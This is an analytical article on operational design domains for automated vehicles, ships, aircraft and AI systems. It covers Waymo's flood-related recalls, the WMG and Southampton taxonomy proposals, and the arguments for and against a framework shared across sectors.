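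How long a ship can safely drift without power depends on what lies downwind. If it drifts at one knot towards rocks two nautical miles away, the crew has two hours to restart the engine or get a tug. If the rocks are a quarter of a nautical mile away, the crew has 15 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues allow for waking a sleeping crew.

An aircraft has to carry its margin as fuel or battery charge. But when only one component leaves its ODD, the aircraft may still be well within its own operating conditions. Torens and colleagues suggest that an air taxi whose landing camera becomes unreliable could hover and try again later, fly to another site or hand over to a pilot. The system should ignore the camera model's output in the meantime.

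No margin helps when a condition changes suddenly, for example because a sensor fails or a car drives onto a patch of ice. The fallback then begins outside the ODD, so its designers must design it for a wider range of conditions than the function it replaces. The range has to be widest for aircraft, because the weather may keep getting worse during the flight to the landing site.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

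On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going, and the flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicles could slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane" on faster roads. The software detected the water, so the main problem was its response, which needed a stricter rule about when to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones, in some cases because they failed to recognise the zones. Better detection would help with this problem.

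Outside data was also available, since two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. As an interim remedy, Waymo in effect narrowed the ODD by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. NHTSA reports that this remedy had reached all the affected vehicles by 20 April.

That didn't prevent another car from becoming stranded in Atlanta after a downpour in May, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Rainfall is a poor proxy for flooding because the depth of water on a road also depends on its drains, its slope and the rain that fell upstream. Before Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September, it made its weather alerts respond faster and improved the software that detects floodwater.

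CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service on 18 November because of heavy rain and flooding. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to an incident database entry, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But one car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city.

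When a company pauses its robotaxi service because of a flood, cars already on the road have to get off it, possibly through streets that are filling with water. Stopping where they are may not be safe, since a parked car can float. T therefore includes the drive to higher ground as well as the few seconds of braking, and the company has to call the pause early enough to allow for that drive.

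## Proposals for a framework shared across sectors

Road vehicles, trains, aircraft, ships, farm machines and mines each have at least one proposed ODD taxonomy, and most of these are based on one for road vehicles. Several research groups want the sectors to share more than this common origin, but disagree about what. A group at the University of Warwick would share the method and leave the detailed attributes to each sector. Another, at the University of Southampton, has tried to write a single taxonomy for many kinds of machine.

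### The Warwick working parties

In March 2022, WMG brought 100 people from across transport to Warwick to discuss whether the land, air and sea sectors could assure safety in a similar way. It then set up three working parties, on the overall safety framework, testing in simulation, and how safe people believe automated transport to be.

Each working party had met three times by February 2023. Regulators dominated the first meetings, and developers and likely users joined later. About halfway through, participants noticed that remotely operated vehicles raised much the same questions as automated ones, so WMG added a tenth meeting on remote operation.

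The 38 contributors included Britain's aviation and maritime regulators, Lloyd's Register, the Met Office, the Port of Dover and the self-driving company Wayve. None was a railway company or rail regulator, so "land" in the study mostly means roads.

WMG published the results in March 2023. They record what the participants agreed on after more than 200 person-days of discussion, which is good evidence of what regulators might accept. WMG did not test the framework on a car, a ship and an aircraft to see whether it worked for all three.

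### A shared method with separate values

The participants sorted the parts of safety assurance into those that land, air and sea have in common and those that differ. These are the main ones that bear on operating conditions:

| Subject | Common to all | Specific to each sector |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The ODD concept, high-level taxonomies, the method of defining an ODD | Detailed attributes |
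| Rules of conduct | The process of making existing rules machine-readable | The rules themselves |
| Acceptable risk | The method of defining "safe enough" | The thresholds |
| Simulation | The process of qualifying a simulator | How closely it must match reality |
| Weather | Modelling the climate and its effects on sensors | Models as accurate as the sector needs |
| Remote operation | Guiding principles | Detailed standards |

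The ODD concept is easy to transfer between sectors. For a mobile robot in a warehouse, Fraunhofer suggests conditions such as having no people, hazardous substances or other machines in the work area. None of these would suit a city bus, but anyone who has read a bus's ODD would understand their purpose.

Sectors could share WMG's method for checking simulators while setting their own accuracy limits. Testers send a real vehicle along a path and a virtual copy along the same path in the simulator, then compare the raw outputs of the real and virtual sensors for both fixed and moving objects. They also audit how the developers built the simulator and check whether its users are competent. The procedure is the same for a car's laser scanner and a ship's sonar. But a parking car might need distances to be right within a few centimetres, while errors of several metres could be acceptable for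 a ship in open water.

Aviation has used simulators more than the other sectors, but mainly to train pilots. Its experience is less relevant here than its reputation suggests, because a simulator that looks realistic to a pilot may still show a camera the wrong kind of glare.

Some items in the common column will be harder to share, such as the definition of a near miss, on which WMG also expects the sectors to agree. Cars routinely pass within two metres of each other, whereas the German B ZERO project wanted an officer on the bridge if another ship would pass within 1.5 nautical miles. A common definition therefore can't use distance. It could use the time left to avoid a collision, but each sector would still need its own figure, because a large ship needs minutes to manoeuvre out of the way and a car needs only seconds.

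Sharing "high-level taxonomies" is also a modest form of agreement. Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements have served as headings for roads, railways, mines and aircraft. These headings help a reader find the wind limit in an unfamiliar document, but they don't determine what the limit covers. WMG expects the keywords to differ too, and the standards it wants include a separate ODD taxonomy for each sector.

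### Progress and the maritime standard

In a 2024 progress report, WMG claimed "widespread adoption" of the ODD concept in aviation and shipping. Its strongest evidence came from aviation, where BSI had adapted its road taxonomy for aircraft. The evidence from shipping was mostly meetings, including a workshop in Tokyo with members of MEGURI2040, Japan's national programme for autonomous ships, and a summit in Singapore a month later.

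WMG also acknowledged that shipping needed a further concept, the operational envelope. The operational design domain was too narrow for the sector where people and automation share the most work.

Aviation's experience with safety management was also influencing British and UN rules for automated driving. BSI had begun a taxonomy of *behaviour* for road vehicles, and WMG planned to start similar work for aircraft and ships.

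WMG intended to start a standard ODD taxonomy for ships within a year, but the international project, ISO 25930, began about two years later. According to DIN's *Ships and marine technology*, work started on 17 August 2026, about seven weeks after the IMO code for autonomous ships took effect. The standard would specify the ODD and the operational envelope together, as the IMO code does.

DIN's entry for the project doesn't mention Warwick. The committee could still draw on WMG's ideas, since Ünal and colleagues list Siddartha Khastgir of WMG as a co-author of the work in which Nakashima and colleagues developed their ship taxonomy.

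A separate project, ISO's *Ships and marine technology*, covers how to divide capabilities and responsibilities between a ship and its remote operators. It assumes that automation performs predictably and can control some functions without supervision "under specified constraints". These constraints seem very similar to an ODD. If the two projects define the constraints differently, a shipbuilder could meet one standard and still have to rewrite them for the other.

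### One taxonomy for land and air

Al-Shareefy and colleagues at Southampton wanted to share the attributes themselves. They were developing a perception system for a drone and needed an ODD that covered everywhere it might fly. Most of what they found in the literature was about cars, so they derived a general taxonomy in three steps:

1. They collected existing taxonomies from standards and research papers, including work on ships and underground mines.
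2. They combined the road taxonomies into one list with five levels of detail and looked for patterns that might apply to any machine.
3. They used their own engineering experience to add conditions that the existing lists had missed.

The result divides a machine's surroundings into natural and man-made, with seven classes in all:

| Surroundings | Class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Moving or cyclical | Birds, wind, tides, seasons |
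| Natural | Static | Trees, rocks, coral reefs |
| Natural | Noise and interference | Thunder, solar flares, the clicks of dolphins |
| Man-made | Information | Satellite navigation |
| Man-made | Moving or changing | Cars, traffic lights, cultural events |
| Man-made | Static | Bridges, buildings, dams |
| Man-made | Noise and interference | Radar, radio signals, city noise |

The classes for noise improve on the road taxonomies, which include little for machines that rely on sound. The remote train driver in DIN's example, who hears the track only through microphones, would need them. Al-Shareefy and colleagues also added the tilt of the horizon in the camera image, which hardly matters for a car on a level road but changes a drone's whole view when it banks.

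The main division, between natural and man-made, is less convincing. A fallen tree and a fallen lamp post are much the same obstacle to a van, but they belong to different halves of the taxonomy. Al-Shareefy and colleagues also apply the division inconsistently, listing urban and industrial landscapes under natural surroundings. People are harder still to place. Pedestrians first appear as natural moving objects, alongside animals and floods, but none of the examples for the seven general classes is a person. If one maker files farm workers under "natural" and another files them under "man-made", a buyer can't compare the two ODDs line by line, which is the main reason for having a common taxonomy.

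The taxonomy covers roads, railways and aircraft so far. For ships and underwater vehicles, it would need attributes such as currents, water pressure and salinity. Al-Shareefy and colleagues also hope to extend it to conditions in space, such as radiation, and on Mars, such as dust storms.

They regard its application to land and air as proof that the process works, but it shows only that the classes can hold both sets of attributes, which is fairly easy when the classes are as broad as "static" and "moving". The drone was a case study for their wider design method, and they report no results from it. A better test would be to write the drone's ODD twice, once from the general taxonomy and once from an aviation one, and see which version left out more.

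Al-Shareefy and colleagues base their case for a hierarchy partly on *Ruling the Operational Boundaries*, a 2023 survey by Mehlhorn, Richter and Shardt. They cite it for the view that arranging attributes in levels helps people model and understand an ODD. The survey was about automated driving, so it is better evidence for using a hierarchy than for using the same one for every machine.

### Whether one grade can fit every machine

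Al-Shareefy and colleagues also propose grading environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging) according to light, weather and geography. The paper doesn't set the boundaries between grades or explain how to grade an environment where some conditions are good and others are bad, such as bright light and a gale.

Even with precise boundaries, one scale could not serve every machine. Take the drone and the pavement robot from the parcel example. The drone could fly in gusts of up to 12 m/s. The robot could work in gusts of up to 15 m/s and climb kerbs of up to 5 cm. Suppose they have to deliver to two streets, and every other condition suits both machines:

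| | Gusts | Kerbs | Drone | Pavement robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First street | 2 m/s | 8 cm | Inside its ODD | Outside its ODD |
| Second street | 14 m/s | 3 cm | Outside its ODD | Inside its ODD |

The robot can cope only with the second street, and the drone only with the first. If the first street has the better grade, the robot's owner will wrongly expect the robot to cope there. If the second has the better grade, the drone's owner will make the same mistake about the drone. If both streets have the same grade, it won't help either owner. Adding more grades wouldn't solve the problem, because the two machines rank the streets in opposite orders.

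Grading each attribute separately works much better. Sailors already grade wind this way on the Beaufort scale, and B ZERO set its limit at force 8. Everyone can use the same scale, and each maker states the highest force its machine can handle. Makers still have to check which end of each scale is harder for their machine, since deeper water is usually easier for a ship and harder for a tractor.

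Alternatively, makers could define grades separately for each product, so the same street might be grade B for a drone and grade E for a robot. A city then couldn't grade its streets once and publish the result, because each new product would need another survey.

Grades may be more useful for collecting training data, which is one of the taxonomy's purposes. A developer could use them to check that a set of images includes difficult light as well as ideal light. This check needs only a rough scale, and confusing a borderline B with a C would do little harm.

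### Sharing a process or a formula

Some groups let each sector choose its own attributes and try to share the method for choosing them. Adedjouma, Botella and colleagues (2024), in *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems*, argue that the focus on cars has held the concept back in other sectors because it comes with too little guidance on systems engineering. Their definition is meant for any sector. It starts from the system's risks and also takes account of technology, regulation and user expectations. Their maritime example shows that engineers can use the process outside the car industry, but a single case can't show that two sectors would get comparable results.

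*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* is more cautious, arguing that defining the context completely "could be an intractable task" when a machine works in the open world, and that existing descriptions often have the wrong level of detail. It recommends defining the context iteratively, adding detail where safety depends on it. This advice applies to any machine, but a fixed common list of attributes would make it slightly harder to follow, because engineers tend to fill in every item whether or not it matters.

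Rabe proposes that sectors share a mathematical form for describing scenarios. Each scenario contains the machine itself, the other moving objects and the environment. Every moving object has a region it may occupy, a range of speeds and a family of possible paths. The same description fits a car or a drone, except that the drone's altitude is stated explicitly because it changes what the camera sees. Logical rules then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway.

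This works well across sectors because avoiding a collision is a similar geometrical problem on a road and in the air. It is less useful for a dishwashing robot, whose main difficulty is how slippery the glass is. The public data sets Rabe plans to use also come from driving, so those tests will provide little evidence of whether the form suits drones.

### Operational design domains for general AI systems

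The widest proposal is to define an ODD for every AI system, including language models that accept text on almost any subject. Khlaaf (2023) makes it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in March 2023 and which appeared again as a preprint in June 2026.

Khlaaf's argument starts from the number of possible uses. A general model has so many that nobody can assess its risks as a whole. Aviation authorities don't try to do this for vehicles: they certify a particular design against particular requirements, and there is no certificate for a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive. Developers should therefore carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. The proposed taxonomy has five categories:

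| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Health, law, transport |
| Users and agents | People who use, train or are subject to the system | End users, people who label data |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more than others | Age, race, disability |
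| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data, computing power, money |

Assessors go through combinations of these categories and look for hazards. In one example, a program that recognises skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin. The entry combines health, end users, training data, race and data as an asset, and the potential harm is a missed cancer. Khlaaf provisionally rates the hazard as critical and probable, the second-highest level on each scale, but leaves how to estimate such likelihoods properly to later research.

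The taxonomy is a useful checklist for finding hazards, and it would probably have prompted someone to ask about darker skin before the program reached a clinic. But it uses the term ODD loosely, because race and money, in this scheme, identify who or what might suffer rather than the conditions in which a system works, such as rainfall for a van. It also gives no values that a running system could compare with a limit, so it can't be used to determine whether the system is inside its ODD at a given moment.

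Setting such limits is especially hard when a system accepts open-ended text, because text has few measurable properties that help to predict how well a model will perform. A question about the dose of a medicine for an adult and the same question about a baby have nearly the same length, language and subject, but a model may answer the first correctly and the second dangerously. The number of possible inputs is a smaller obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs just 20 tokens long, but a drone's camera can produce even more different images, and the drone's makers can still set limits on brightness, blur and height because these measurements help to predict the model's performance.

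Users, unlike weather, also react to limits. The makers of a van have to worry about heavy rain, but the rain does not change in response to the limits they specify. If a chatbot refuses a request, the person can reword it and try again, perhaps until they find a gap in the specification.

Developers can make a system's operational design domain easier to specify by narrowing the product. A clinic's program might accept only photographs from one type of skin camera and return one of a few diagnoses. Its developers could then state limits for focus, lighting, skin tone and type of lesion, much as EASA expects for a machine-learning component in an aircraft. Developers can also limit what the system can do, for example by capping a robot arm's speed whatever movement the model chooses.

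Neither is much help for a general chatbot, which is useful mainly because it accepts almost any request. Khlaaf's rule of one assessment for each use is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which use a request belongs to. When a pupil asks a homework assistant about a rash, the application changes from education to health even though the software is the same.

### The case for sharing

The most obvious test of a common framework would be to have separate teams write ODDs for a car, a ship and an aircraft, using both the framework and the sectors' own methods, and compare the results. None of these groups reports such a test, so the case for sharing rests on argument and on what sectors have already borrowed.

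The University of Warwick's *Our Sectors* argues that a shared framework would let sectors reuse tools, processes and investment. Small sectors have the most to gain. Car makers can pay for their own scenario languages and software for finding contradictions, but a company that makes a few dozen mining machines a year probably can't. Researchers in mining and shipping have already used the road taxonomy for similar reasons.

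Qualified auditors are also scarce. WMG found no benchmark qualification for auditing the assurance of automated transport, and it thinks all the sectors could draw on the same pool of auditors. This is plausible up to a point, since an auditor who notices that a van's speed limit should depend on rain would probably notice the same kind of gap in a ship's ODD. But she might not know that a ship sits lower in shallow water as it speeds up, so she would need a sailor's help.

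Weather is the easiest part of a framework to share across sectors. Rain of a given intensity weakens a laser beam by about the same amount over the same distance whether the scanner is on a lorry or a ferry, so one good model of that effect could serve both. WMG is right to still allow for separate weather models, because ferries must detect objects kilometres away and drones need wind data for the height at which they fly.

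The most persuasive argument for a shared framework is that some journeys cross from one sector to another. Suppose a driverless lorry brings a container to an automated crane, which loads it onto an autonomous ship. The transfer can go ahead only when conditions are inside all three ODDs. If the lorry's limit for gusts is 20 m/s, the crane's is 15 and the moored ship's is 12, loading has to stop at 12 m/s. The port can work this out only if all three makers measure gusts in the same way.

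There can also be conditions that no sector covers. For example, a drone might deliver spare parts to a ship at anchor. BSI's aviation taxonomy excludes dedicated maritime operations, so the drone's makers would have to find terms for a rolling deck elsewhere. The ship's makers may never have considered an aircraft landing on it. Each ODD could be complete by its own sector's standards and still omit the landing.

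WMG has an interest in the outcome, since it reports more than 20 research projects and over £15 million of funding in this field. It also cites a forecast from Britain's automated-transport strategy that the industry could be worth £42 billion to the country by 2035. The forecast gives the government a reason to pay attention, but it isn't evidence that a common framework would improve safety.

### The case for separation

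Regulators are the main obstacle to a shared framework. Aviation's four reasons for not adopting the road standards all concerned rules, evidence and procedure. An aviation authority has to answer for air accidents, so it won't want to wait for road and shipping authorities to agree before it changes a definition. Even within aviation, the joint standard on machine learning is behind schedule, and a committee that also had to satisfy ship owners and tractor makers would be unlikely to work faster.

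Common wording can also hide differences in evidence. A pavement robot and an aircraft component might both have an ODD that includes rain of up to 6 mm an hour. A few weeks of trials might be enough to support that limit for the robot, which moves at walking pace and can stop, but supporting it for the aircraft component could take years. A buyer who sees the same limit in both ODDs may assume that the evidence behind them is similar. WMG rightly leaves the safety thresholds to each sector, but they would have to appear next to the ODD for the buyer to notice the difference.

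Existing practice is hard to replace. Shipping has just put the operational envelope into an international code, and machinery makers have long had their own "limits of the machinery". Aviation uses "operational domain" for something road engineers call an ODD, and changing that now would mean rewriting guidance that applicants already follow. Kaakai and colleagues also need categories for bad data, which a city official comparing shuttles would never use. These are reasons to leave working systems alone, but they are weaker in sectors with little to replace, such as humanoid robots.

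A finding from the road sector is more awkward for both sides. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) identified what engineers need from an ODD by reviewing standards and industry reports, then looked for research methods that meet those needs. They concluded that a single ODD description could not support every use because the needs differed too much. For instance, passengers want to know whether a shuttle runs in light rain, while the people who build its simulator need to know the size of the raindrops.

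If one description isn't enough for cars, a single document for cars, ships and aircraft is unlikely to work. But the need for several descriptions within one sector also weakens the case for dividing everything by sector. Engineers who simulate rain for cars may have more in common with those who simulate it for ships than with the colleagues who write the car's handbook. The simulation engineers could share a detailed description of rain, while each sector kept its own handbooks and approval documents.

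DIN's rail taxonomy allows for something like this, since its modules were meant to be reusable by others. The ISO group on ships now has a chance to try it. The group started after the road, rail and British aviation taxonomies were available, and it will need terms for rain, fog and wind whatever it decides about envelopes. It could adopt the road standard's limit of 2.5 mm an hour for light rain or set its own.
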